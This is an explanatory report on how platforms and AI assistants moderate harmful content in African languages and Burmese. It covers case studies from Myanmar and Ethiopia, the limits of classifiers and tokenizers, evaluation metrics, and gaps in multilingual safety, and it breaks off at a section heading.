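# Content Moderation Gaps in African Languages and What They Imply for Releasing Generative AI

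## How platforms and AI assistants filter harmful content, and why languages differ

Content moderation is the work of finding, reviewing and acting on posts that break a platform's rules. Facebook, TikTok, X and similar platforms use both software and paid staff, and their success depends heavily on the language of the post. They can check a threat in English with software trained on vast amounts of English text and, if needed, have someone who reads English review it, but they may have neither the software nor the staff to do this in Igbo or Tigrinya. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests with a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. These assistants have their own filters, which also tend to work best in English.

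Much of the detailed public evidence on this gap comes from a few countries. In *Lost in Translation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) write that critics faulted platforms for not acting against content that incited violence in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Myanmar. Kenya is usually included too, because Nairobi had a moderation centre and because the killing of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor whom Facebook posts had targeted, led to a lawsuit there. These cases drew attention because things went badly, so they are not a representative sample of markets with neglected languages.

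### One post on Facebook

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has disclosed more about individual decisions than its rivals, so its process serves as the example here. Software called a classifier first labels each new post, for example as hate speech or not. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model makes the prediction and a separate system acts on it by deleting the post, showing it to fewer people or sending it to human review. Users can also report posts. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that software ranks the posts awaiting review by how fast they are spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to break a rule. A paid human reviewer then decides. Users have been able to appeal decisions on individual posts since 2018, when the company announced the change in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding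 Our Appeals Process* (Bickert, 2018). The final appeal is to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta.

In July 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, a user wrote in Amharic that Tigrayan civilians had helped rebel forces to rape and loot in the town of Raya Kobo. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, Meta's Amharic classifier scored the post too low for automatic removal, though the system predicted that many people would see it. Meta still sent it to a reviewer as part of a sample used to improve the classifier. The reviewer, who read Amharic, removed it as hate speech after it had been up for about a day. The user appealed, and a second Amharic reader upheld the removal. After the Board took the case, Meta decided that it had made a mistake and restored the post. The Board then ordered Meta to remove it again under a different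 rule, which bans unverifiable rumours that add to the risk of violence.

So even a complete process produced four inconsistent decisions. But everyone involved was at least arguing about the right issue, namely what the author had accused Tigrayan civilians of doing.

The Oversight Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* describes a video that a Nigerian user posted in December 2023. It showed two bleeding men, apparently beaten for having sex with each other, while bystanders questioned them in Igbo. The user's mocking caption was in English, so Meta's software classified the whole post as English and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. Ninety-two users reported the video 112 times. Two reviewers found no violation, and a third agreed on appeal. The video stayed up for about five months and drew more than 3.6 million views, until the Board raised it with Meta. While answering the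 Board's questions, Meta misidentified the language again, this time as Swahili.

Language was only part of the problem, because the caption broke Meta's rules by itself and English speakers could read it. Meta said the reviewers considered only a rule on bullying and overlooked the others. Correct routing would not have sent the video to an Igbo speaker either. Meta had a few Igbo speakers for cases escalated to specialists but none for ordinary review, because it judged demand for moderation in Igbo to be low. Yet tens of millions of people speak the language, and if demand means the number of posts labelled as Igbo, a video that the software labels as English is not counted. Posts in languages without ordinary reviewers go to what Meta calls language-agnostic reviewers, who work from machine translation.

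When a language has neither a classifier nor reviewers who speak it, each step of moderation weakens the next. Without a classifier, a post reaches the review queue only if somebody reports it, and reports are a poor guide to harm. For *From Detection to Counterspeech*, Chala (2026) interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and activists, who described rival political groups mass-reporting each other's posts. A reviewer who reads Amharic can tell a malicious report from an honest one, but a reviewer relying on a bad translation often can't. One participant showed Chala an Afan Oromo post that Facebook had translated so badly that the reader could not tell whether it attacked a group, defended it or merely reported an event. Appeals depend on the same translation. Since Meta's classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, a language without reviewers also supplies few examples for building a better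 classifier.

One tool, matching, doesn't depend on understanding the language. Once Meta has marked a video as forbidden, software can find copies of it whatever the people in it are saying. But somebody has to recognise the first copy, and in the Igbo case Meta added the video to its matching system only after the Board had found more copies on Facebook.

In *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* (2024), its reply to the Board, Meta promised better language detection and AI-written notes to alert reviewers to local slurs and events. It also argued that reviewers from the right region often judge content well without knowing the language, which is plausible for a video of a beating but much less so for a proverb. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move from systems that covered about 80 languages to newer AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of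 people online. This is a large increase, but coverage only means that the software returns a verdict, and Meta gives no accuracy figure for any single language.

### One request to an AI assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant, in Hausa, to write a message urging attacks on a neighbouring ethnic group. Nothing has been posted yet, so other users have nothing to report, and the safeguards sit around the model itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists layers that include a usage policy, model training, tests for harmful output, and enforcement while people use the product.

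Developers begin with safety training, in which they show the model which answers people prefer so that it learns to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. They often train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use it to score candidate answers, so that the assistant can learn from far more examples than people could grade by hand. Testers then try to draw out harmful answers before release. After release, a separate guard model may screen the request, the answer or both. If the request gets through, the assistant fulfils it, refuses it, or gives an off-target or garbled reply, known as deflection. Afterwards the company's analysts can look for patterns of misuse, and users can report problems. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives an email address for such reports. But a user who asked for a harmful message and got it has little reason to report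 it, and no other user has seen the exchange.

Each of these layers needs material in the user's language. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that companies usually add safety work in languages other than English later and less thoroughly, with translated examples, fewer human raters and less adversarial testing. Of the 207 safety studies they reviewed, only 18 seriously evaluated low-resource languages. They also report that reward models reach 49 to 50% accuracy in such languages. That is no better than chance when the task is to pick the better of two answers, so an assistant can learn little from these models about what to refuse. Refusals learned in English may still carry over to a language such as Hausa, but how far they do has to be tested for each model.

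### Why a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training software, regardless of how many people speak it. Lucas and colleagues count some 200 million Swahili speakers, yet Nicholas and Bhatia, using a classification based on the data available in 2020, list Swahili as low-resource, along with Amharic, Tigrinya and Burmese. English has its own category in that classification. About 16% of the world's population speaks English, but nearly 64% of websites are in English.

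The reasons are mostly historical. Colonial governments promoted English at the expense of local languages, and American technology companies later built their products in English first. Researchers then focused on languages that already had plenty of data, and their work produced more data in those languages. mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, was trained on 15.5 gigabytes of English and about 10 megabytes of Yoruba, a ratio of roughly 1,500 to one.

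The available text can also be the wrong kind. For many African languages, the clean text comes largely from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records, which are written very differently from the threats people make against their neighbours. Moderation also needs thousands of real posts that speakers have labelled as hateful or harmless. Labelling costs money, and the speakers have to understand the relevant politics.

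Companies try to get round the shortage with multilingual models, which learn from many languages at once and apply patterns from languages with plenty of text to those with little. This works better for grammar than for insults. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of the Basque word for "dove", which can be an emasculating slur, whereas the English word suggests peace. In Amharic and Afan Oromo, Chala explains, hateful meaning often sits in proverbs, religious phrases or shifting nicknames for a group, which a list of bad words misses. Software that assigns one language to each post also works poorly when speakers switch languages mid-sentence. Dialects add to the problem because the available text tends to favour some varieties of a language over others.

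### Ge'ez script and the missing characters

Amharic and Tigrinya pose a separate difficulty because both use Ge'ez script. Each character stands for a consonant together with a vowel, so the script has far more characters than the Latin alphabet. Tigrinya has eight characters beyond the basic Ge'ez set.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. The makers of the list usually fill it with pieces that are frequent in the training text, so common English words get their own tokens, while an Amharic word may be split into several. If a character is missing from the list, the tokenizer may replace the whole word with a marker that means "unknown", and the word's meaning is lost. Nicholas and Bhatia cite a Tigrinya character as an example. Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages*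 (2023) brought the problem to a wider public during the debate over Facebook's conduct in the Tigray war.

More recent measurements suggest that total loss is rarer than those accounts imply, at least in XLM-R, a multilingual model that Meta developed and has used to detect harmful content. Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026), in *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, found that the model's tokenizer could reproduce 99.5% of a test set of Tigrinya words exactly. The problem was that it fragmented words, averaging 2.07 tokens per word in Amharic and 3.13 in Tigrinya. Adding 30,000 Ge'ez-script tokens lowered the averages to 1.49 and 1.69.

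Splitting text better did not reliably improve the model, however. After further training on Amharic and Tigrinya text, the new version was slightly better at recognising names and about the same at judging sentiment, but clearly worse at answering questions. In a test on Tigrinya names, using the new tokens without that further training lowered accuracy by about seven points. Repairing a tokenizer is easy, but these languages lack the text needed to make the repair useful.

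### Precision, recall and F1

Tests of classifiers commonly use three measures. Suppose 20 out of 100 posts are hateful, and a classifier flags 10 posts, 8 of them hateful.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of all harmful posts that the classifier catches, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The other 12 stay up, which is under-enforcement. Removing the two harmless posts that the classifier flagged would be over-enforcement. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 53%. Accuracy would be a bad guide, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 80 posts in 100.

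The same classifier gives different results depending on how sure it must be before it flags a post:

| Setting | Posts flagged | Hateful posts among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 4 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Middle | 10 | 8 | 80% | 40% | 53% |
| Loose | 40 | 18 | 45% | 90% | 60% |

The loose setting has the best F1, but it also flags 22 harmless posts. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged posts, but probably not if software deletes them. Meta moved towards a stricter setting in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

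### Why missing coverage does not show

Suppose the example also includes a second language, again with 100 posts and 20 hateful ones, but no classifier that can read it. If the first language stays at the middle setting, the platform still flags 10 posts and is right about 8, so its combined precision is still 80%. Its figures for the second language show no violations. True recall across both languages has halved, from 40% to 20%, but nobody can calculate it without knowing about the 32 hateful posts the software missed. That requires people who speak each language to read a sample of all posts, flagged or not.

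Chala, who tested three classifiers on Amharic and Afan Oromo posts, points out that a tool that cannot process a language produces zero outputs, which in aggregate statistics look the same as an absence of harmful posts. Published figures seldom help distinguish the two. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a global measure of "enforcement precision", which Social Media Today put at 90%. A language in which Meta removes nothing cannot lower that figure. Meta also told the Board that it checks its accuracy on random samples of violating content. Taken literally, that excludes any post that neither software nor a reviewer marked as violating.

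Likewise, if an AI assistant's guard model cannot detect harmful requests in Tigrinya, the company's logs will contain hardly any Tigrinya requests flagged as harmful, however many users send.

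## Myanmar: Facebook with few Burmese-speaking reviewers

Facebook spread through Myanmar much faster than the company hired people who could read Burmese, the country's main language. Reuters' August 2018 investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, drew on interviews with former reviewers and on messages between Facebook employees and Myanmar activists and researchers in a private Facebook group. It reports that only 1.1% of the population used the internet in 2012. In 2013 the government let two foreign phone companies into the market, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Operators then let customers use Facebook without paying for data. The number of Facebook users rose from 1.2 million in 2014 to 18 million in 2018, about a third of the population.

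Ethnic violence in Myanmar had started before most people there were online. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in the west of the country. Myanmar is largely Buddhist, and many people there regard the Rohingya as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. In 2012, clashes between Rohingya and Rakhine Buddhists killed scores of people and drove 140,000 from their homes. By then Facebook already had hateful pages, including one called the "Kalar Beheading Gang" ("kalar" is a slur for Muslims).

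Facebook heard about the problem as early as November 2013, when Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, met its head of communications and public policy. The executive put her in touch with other staff, but she told Reuters that they could not deal with the problem. In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler sent Facebook examples, including a page whose Burmese title contained a promise to "genocide" all Muslims. Schissler and David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, both gave talks at Facebook's headquarters in 2015. In Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), local activists recall emailing the company to ask how to get it to review dangerous posts in an emergency, and getting no reply.

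### Who could read the posts

The reviewer counts up to June 2018 come from Reuters. A Facebook spokesperson gave the last count for Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Where they worked | Facebook users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | Dublin | 1.2 million |
| During 2015 | 2, rising to about 4 | Dublin and Manila | 7.3 million |
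| April to June 2018 | 3, plus a team of about 60 | Dublin; Kuala Lumpur | 18 million |
| November 2018 | 99 | not stated | 18 million |

At first, hiring didn't keep pace with user growth. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for every 1.2 million users in 2014 and one for about every 1.8 million in 2015. By November 2018 the ratio was about one to 180,000. None of these figures is from August 2017, when the worst violence began. A Facebook official told Reuters in 2018 that it was "impossible to know" how many Burmese-speaking reviewers the company had worldwide, but that it was not enough.

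Facebook outsourced most of this work to Accenture, a consulting firm, under the code name Project Honey Badger. Accenture's first reviewers of Myanmar posts were in Manila and spoke English. One of them told Reuters that when they came across possible hate speech in Burmese, they said they did not know the language and left the problem to Facebook. By 2016 Accenture had moved the project to Kuala Lumpur, where it expected to recruit Burmese speakers more easily. Former reviewers there said they judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and were trained to leave a post up when in doubt. Facebook said it set no quota. As late as August 2018, Facebook had no employees in Myanmar.

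These reviewers mostly checked posts that users had reported, and the reporting system was also flawed. Activists complained about a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine that appeared under a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo broke no rule. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the user had reported the photo and not the comment above it, according to messages seen by Reuters. A reviewer shown only the photo would have missed the comment even if they could read Burmese.

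### Zawgyi and Unicode

Burmese text was also hard for software to process because people in Myanmar stored it in two incompatible ways. Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the international standard for which number stands for which character. Most phones in Myanmar used another system, Zawgyi, which used numbers from the same range for different characters. A message typed in one system looked garbled on a phone set to the other, and nothing in the text marked which system the writer had used.

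Zawgyi also allowed words that looked identical on screen to be stored as different number sequences. Facebook's 2019 account of the repair, *Integrating autoconversion*, compares this to a script in which CAT and CTA read the same. A search for one sequence misses the other, and a classifier that has learned one version of a slur may not recognise another. Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* explains that machine translation is less accurate for the same reason. Reviewers had to know which system a post used before they could read it properly. Zawgyi did not support minority languages such as Shan and Mon at all.

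Reuters found a post from August 2017 that called for killing every "kalar" in Myanmar. Facebook's translation feature rendered it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistake does not show how its classifier would have handled the post. But an English-speaking reviewer who relied on that translation would have found nothing to remove.

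Around autumn 2018, about a year after the massacres, Facebook began converting all Burmese text to Unicode before running its classifiers. The converter uses examples to estimate which character-code sequences are more common in each encoding, and it is less accurate on short comments. The encoding problem was easier than the shortage of Amharic or Tigrinya text because engineers could largely fix it without understanding the posts.

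### What happened in 2017, and who blamed Facebook

On 25 August 2017, after a Rohingya insurgent group attacked police and army posts, the army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine. Soldiers executed men and boys, raped women and burned villages. About 392 villages were wholly or partly destroyed and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, according to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026), an opinion article that draws on the International Court of Justice's findings. Myanmar maintained that it was fighting terrorism. On 19 November 2026, the court held by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the country had committed genocide.

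In March 2018, members of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media, above all Facebook, had played a "determining role" in sowing division, Devex reported. CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, an entry in a database on cyber law, quotes the mission's later findings, which described hate speech as "fertile ground for incitement to violence". The mission's 2018 report was more careful about cause and effect than "determining role" implies, calling for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world violence.

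That August, a day after the Reuters investigation appeared, Facebook admitted that "we have been too slow to prevent misinformation and hate speech", according to NDTV. It had also commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. The assessment came out in November 2018 and concluded that the company had not done enough, and Facebook agreed, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.

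Both admissions were about failing to stop other people's misuse of the platform. Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) made a more serious accusation, that Meta's own algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence. If that is right, more reviewers would have only partly solved the problem, because they would have been removing posts that the company's own software was spreading.

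### The repairs and how well they worked

In 2018, Facebook took down many pages linked to Myanmar's military, including the commander-in-chief's. A company spokesperson told Frontier Myanmar that Facebook's software found 63% of the hate speech the company removed in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 before any user reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017.

That figure means that of every 100 hateful posts Facebook removed, its software found 63 before users reported them. It leaves out hateful posts that stayed up, so it does not measure recall, and it can rise because users have stopped reporting. Some of the increase was probably real improvement, since it was large and came just after Facebook had repaired its handling of Zawgyi and hired dozens of reviewers.

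In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's moderation by submitting eight adverts in Burmese that contained explicit hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before they could run. It later repeated the test in Ethiopia and Kenya. Eight adverts is a small sample, and adverts go through a different process from ordinary posts. But Facebook's failure to reject any of them is hard to excuse, because it checks adverts before anyone sees them and Myanmar was the country where it had most publicly promised to do better.

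In a larger test, the software did better, but user reports rarely led to removal. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful Facebook posts, collected between August 2025 and July 2026, for a month each. By the end of that month, 132 of them (57%) had disappeared. The group reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts, and Facebook removed three. It removed 13 more on appeal, which left 84 online. More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya.

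Users may have deleted some of the 132 posts themselves, and outsiders can't tell because Facebook shows them the same notice however a post disappears. The posts were also not a random sample. Human Rights Myanmar reported the most dangerous ones immediately and left them out of the test, so the results are weak evidence of how Facebook handles explicit calls to kill. The group links its findings to Meta's worldwide cut in proactive moderation after January 2025, but it has no earlier test by the same method to compare with.

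### The lawsuits

Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion in late 2021, according to AFP's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). The first plaintiff in the US class action had fled Myanmar after the military detained her father in 2012. She argued that Facebook's algorithms had promoted extremist content about her people. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in January 2024, according to Law360's *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

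On 28 April 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). The lower court had not mentioned that law, the law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid it by asking the judges to apply foreign law, but this failed, as internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* describes. They then asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request in June 2026, as Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports, and the dismissal still stood at that point.

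So the US courts rejected the claim without weighing evidence on whether Facebook had contributed to the violence. The International Court of Justice could not hear the claim either, because it decides disputes between states and has no power over companies.

### Did the posts cause the violence?

Facebook carried a campaign of hatred, and the army ran much of it. Solomon recounts that the judges in The Hague examined a network of 43 pages with ties to the military. Between July and December 2017, 36 of those pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech. The commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. According to AFP, many of the other pages looked unrelated to the army, so readers could not easily tell who was behind them.

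The International Court of Justice accepted that posts had encouraged violence and hatred, but rejected the charge of direct and public incitement to genocide by 14 votes to one. It was not satisfied that the posts were made with the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or appealed directly for genocide. It did treat the campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent, and found that it had, together with discriminatory laws, "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". At the hearings in January 2026, a lawyer for The Gambia, which brought the case, pointed to a Facebook video from August 2017 in which a soldier encouraged violence against the Rohingya (Johnson, 2026, *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears*).

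Evidence on amplification is thinner. Amnesty International is confident that it happened, and a business that sells advertising has a reason to show people whatever holds their attention. But Human Rights Myanmar, which is critical of Meta, spent months trying to measure amplification and gave up because platforms disclose too little about what they recommend. The Gambia also wanted Facebook's internal data for its case (Taipei Times, 2021). Without such data, outsiders can count hateful posts but can't tell how many people saw them through algorithmic recommendations.

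It is harder still to show that better moderation would have prevented deaths. Madden told PBS that the 2012 violence displaced 140,000 people when Facebook had only a few hundred thousand users in the country. The first plaintiff's father disappeared into detention that same year. In 2017 the army did most of the killing. It had a chain of command, its own publications and decades of discriminatory law behind it, and its soldiers could follow orders without seeing anything on Facebook. Facebook also left the commander-in-chief's page up until a year after the massacres, but this wasn't mainly a language problem, because it could have known whose page it was without any Burmese speakers.

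Critics can fairly reply that Facebook may still have contributed once it had 15 million users, even though the events of 2012 prove that such violence could happen without it. The army already had guns and newspapers but still ran dozens of disguised pages, presumably because it thought public opinion mattered. The crackdown then drew little outcry from the Buddhist majority. The plaintiffs in the US suit called Facebook "a substantial cause" of the genocide, as quoted in the Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta*, and that claim allows for other causes. Still, the evidence that Facebook contributed to public hostility is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many lives moderators could have saved.

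The case for prevention is probably stronger when civilians attack, since a rumour can gather a crowd within hours. In October 2026 attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips on Facebook appeared to show Rohingya youths challenging Malays to a fight. Police believe the clips triggered the attack, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), and one of the men shown says somebody misused his photo to make them. Quick removal might have helped, but the clips were part of a months-long campaign of AI-generated videos, so taking down two might only have delayed the violence.

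## Ethiopia: Facebook during the Tigray war and after

When war broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020, Facebook could already have learned from Myanmar. About a year earlier, it had also put Ethiopia in its highest category of risk for violence. The company had therefore seen the danger, and the important question is how much moderation capacity it had built before the fighting started.

The war grew out of a dispute between the federal government of Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray. Forces from Eritrea and the neighbouring Amhara region backed the government. According to Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023), sectarian violence killed hundreds of thousands of Ethiopians over those years, most of them in this war. A peace deal ended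 the war in November 2022, but Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) reports that the truce has since collapsed.

By Meta's count, fewer than one in ten Ethiopians used Facebook in 2021. Facebook still mattered as a source of news, because Ethiopian media barely covered the areas affected by the conflict. Experts told the Oversight Board that people turned to it to find out what was happening there.

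### Which languages Facebook could handle

VICE's *How Facebook Is Stoking a Civil War in Ethiopia* reports that an internal audit in 2020 found Facebook had no software to detect hate speech in Amharic or Afan Oromo, the country's two largest languages. Crisis Group reports that the company started work on such software at the end of that year, around the time the war began. In November 2021, *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, by Meta directors Ndegwa and Smith, listed four languages in which the company could review content and two in which it could detect hate speech automatically. By April 2023 the software covered all four.

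| Language | Human review, November 2021 | Automatic detection, November 2021 | Automatic detection, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Afan Oromo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somali | Yes | None claimed | Yes |
| Tigrinya | Yes | None claimed | Yes |

A year into the war, Facebook did not claim to have automatic detection in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, where the war started. This gap probably exposed Tigrayans less than it seems to, because much of the abuse against them was in Amharic. It would have mattered more for hateful posts by Tigrinya speakers, including those from Eritrea.

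Accounts differ on when Meta hired human reviewers for Ethiopian languages. Sources close to Meta told Crisis Group that the company hired moderators familiar with at least two Ethiopian languages only in 2022, which would contradict what Ndegwa and Smith had written the year before. But two people who read Amharic reviewed the Raya Kobo post in 2021, so Meta had some Amharic reviewers by then. The sources may have meant reviewers who each knew two of the languages, or they may have been wrong about the date. It remains unclear how many reviewers Meta had for Afan Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, since a company can truthfully say that it reviews a language if it employs one person who reads it.

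### Meta's figures and the leaked documents

Ndegwa and Smith also wrote that Meta had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia across Facebook and Instagram between May and October 2021, and had detected about 98% of them before any user reported them. The two called these efforts "industry-leading".

The remaining 2%, which came from user reports, is about 1,840 items in six months, or ten a day for a country of some 110 million people. Software less than a year old found the rest. Accounts from people who were reporting posts at the time suggest that the number was low because the reporting system worked poorly, rather than because the software left users little to report. Berhan Taye, an independent researcher, told VICE that users who reported plainly hateful posts were often told that the posts broke no rule. Taye and other volunteers could get some posts removed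 only by sending spreadsheets of them directly to Facebook's human rights staff, who frequently asked them to explain the context.

Like the 63% that Facebook gave for Myanmar, the 98% leaves out everything the company missed. An internal document that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked in 2021 includes an estimate that Facebook might act on as little as 3 to 5% of hate on the platform. The estimate was not specific to Ethiopia, but if Facebook acted on 5% there too, the 92,000 items came out of roughly 1.8 million. The leaked documents also showed that Facebook's main hate speech algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Afan Oromo. Meta's November 2021 claim may still have been accurate, because the company had been adding detection in the meantime, but it published no measure of how well the new software worked.

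The best-known number from this period is one moderator for roughly every 64,000 Ethiopians. According to Crisis Group, the South African publication The Continent calculated it from Haugen's documents. The figure is hard to interpret, though critics cite it as proof of neglect. Taken literally, it would mean about 1,700 moderators for Ethiopia alone. Yet the closure of Meta's moderation centre in Nairobi, which handled posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa, eliminated only a little over 200 jobs, according to Nothias, a researcher at New York University. If the figure refers to Facebook users instead, it would imply at most about 170 moderators, which is more believable. It would also mean that Ethiopia had nearly three times as many moderators per user as Myanmar did after Facebook's hiring there in 2018. Facebook refused to tell VICE how many moderators worked in Ethiopian languages, so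 the ratio is weak evidence either for or against neglect.

In December 2021, the month of its Raya Kobo decision, the Oversight Board called for an independent assessment of how well Meta's moderation performed in countries with severe conflict. Meta replied that it had already done a sufficient assessment of its own, which it could not publish for safety and privacy reasons. Meta was free to refuse because the request was not a ruling on an individual post, but it had accepted an outside assessment for Myanmar. Crisis Group adds that Meta told the Board it had improved its algorithms and hired new moderators for Ethiopia, but that the Board could not confirm the numbers.

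Some of Meta's measures in 2021 did not depend on reading Amharic well. According to Ndegwa and Smith, Meta showed people fewer posts that had passed through a chain of two or more sharers, and let Ethiopians lock their profiles so that strangers could not download their photos. Such steps work equally well in every language, but they also limit how widely useful posts spread. Gathimba, who is strongly critical of Meta, cites a leaked document and writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removal would have hurt its measure of how much users interact with each other. If so, hiring more people who read Amharic would not have solved the whole problem.

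### The adverts that Facebook approved

In 2022 Global Witness tested Meta's claims with the method it had used for Burmese. It worked with Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and Dagim Afework Mekonnen, an independent researcher who had collected examples of Amharic hate speech from Facebook. They picked 12 of the worst examples, four against each of the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan ethnic groups. Some called directly for people to be killed, starved or "cleansed" from an area, and others compared people to animals. According to Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’*, none used coded language.

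The group submitted each text as a picture with a plain background. Facebook approved all 12, and the group again withdrew them before they could run. When the group told Meta, a spokesperson agreed that the adverts broke the rules and should not have been approved. A week later the group submitted two more real examples of Amharic hate speech, and Facebook approved both within hours.

Fourteen adverts are enough to conclude that Facebook was very probably approving more than 80% of adverts like these. If the rate had been 80%, the chance of it approving all 14 would have been only about 4%.

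The test is less clear evidence of how Facebook handles ordinary posts. Global Witness argues that Facebook must do even worse with those, because the company says it holds adverts to a stricter standard. But users had reported all 12 texts when they first appeared as posts, and seven were no longer on Facebook by the time of the test. This suggests that Facebook's reviewers could recognise at least some of this material as hateful once they saw it, and that the advert checks did not use that knowledge. The image format may also have made the adverts harder to catch, since software has to extract Ge'ez characters from a picture before it can classify them. Because every advert was in Amharic, the test can't show whether Facebook would have stopped the same content in English.

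Meta said in its defence that it can review adverts again after they go live, and that both machines and people make mistakes. That might explain one or two approvals out of 12, but not the two that came after the warning. The five original posts that were still on Facebook undermine the defence just as much, because users had already reported them.

### When people who speak the language disagree

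Hiring more speakers of Amharic and Tigrinya would have helped, but a 2025 study by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) suggests that fluency is not enough. As allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* reports, the researchers took 340 posts from a set of 5.5 million on X, formerly Twitter. Over four months, seven experts fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English labelled the posts for different kinds of harm. They disagreed 71% of the time at first, and still disagreed 40% of the time after five meetings to discuss their differences.

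One Amharic post translates as "Clean the cockroaches". To understand it, a reader had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. An annotator who had been in Tigray during the war missed the meaning because a communications blackout there had kept them from seeing how people were talking online. Another annotator, who lived abroad and had spent the war archiving hateful posts, recognised it at once.

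Differences in dialect also led annotators to disagree. The Tigrinya word "weyane" means "revolutionary". Eritreans use it to refer to the TPLF, but Tigrayans do not. During the war, the government's side used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the TPLF. The annotators learned of these differences only when they discussed why they had labelled a post differently. A company that hires Tigrinya speakers from only one side of the Eritrean border might never learn that the word has another reading.

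Paid moderators rarely get to have such discussions. The researchers interviewed 15 people who had moderated African content for companies, and found that hierarchy, working conditions and inflexible rules kept them from raising disagreements. One quality analyst said the job turns moderators "into robots" who must follow the policy regardless of what they know about a post. DAIR recommends hiring speakers of different dialects, holding regular meetings and ending harsh penalties for moderators whose accuracy scores fall below the standard. Ending these penalties matters because a moderator's score usually depends on agreeing with someone else's decision. If experts with unlimited time still disagree on two posts in five, a low score may reflect an honest difference of opinion.

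The study is limited as evidence about Facebook because it looked at posts on X, and labelling 340 of them does not measure how many harmful posts any platform removed. The posts may also have been unusually difficult to label. But the result complicates the use of precision and recall, the usual measures of classifiers, because both assume that somebody knows which posts are really hateful. A classifier that reproduced one expert's labels perfectly would still score poorly when tested against another's.

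### The killing of Meareg Amare

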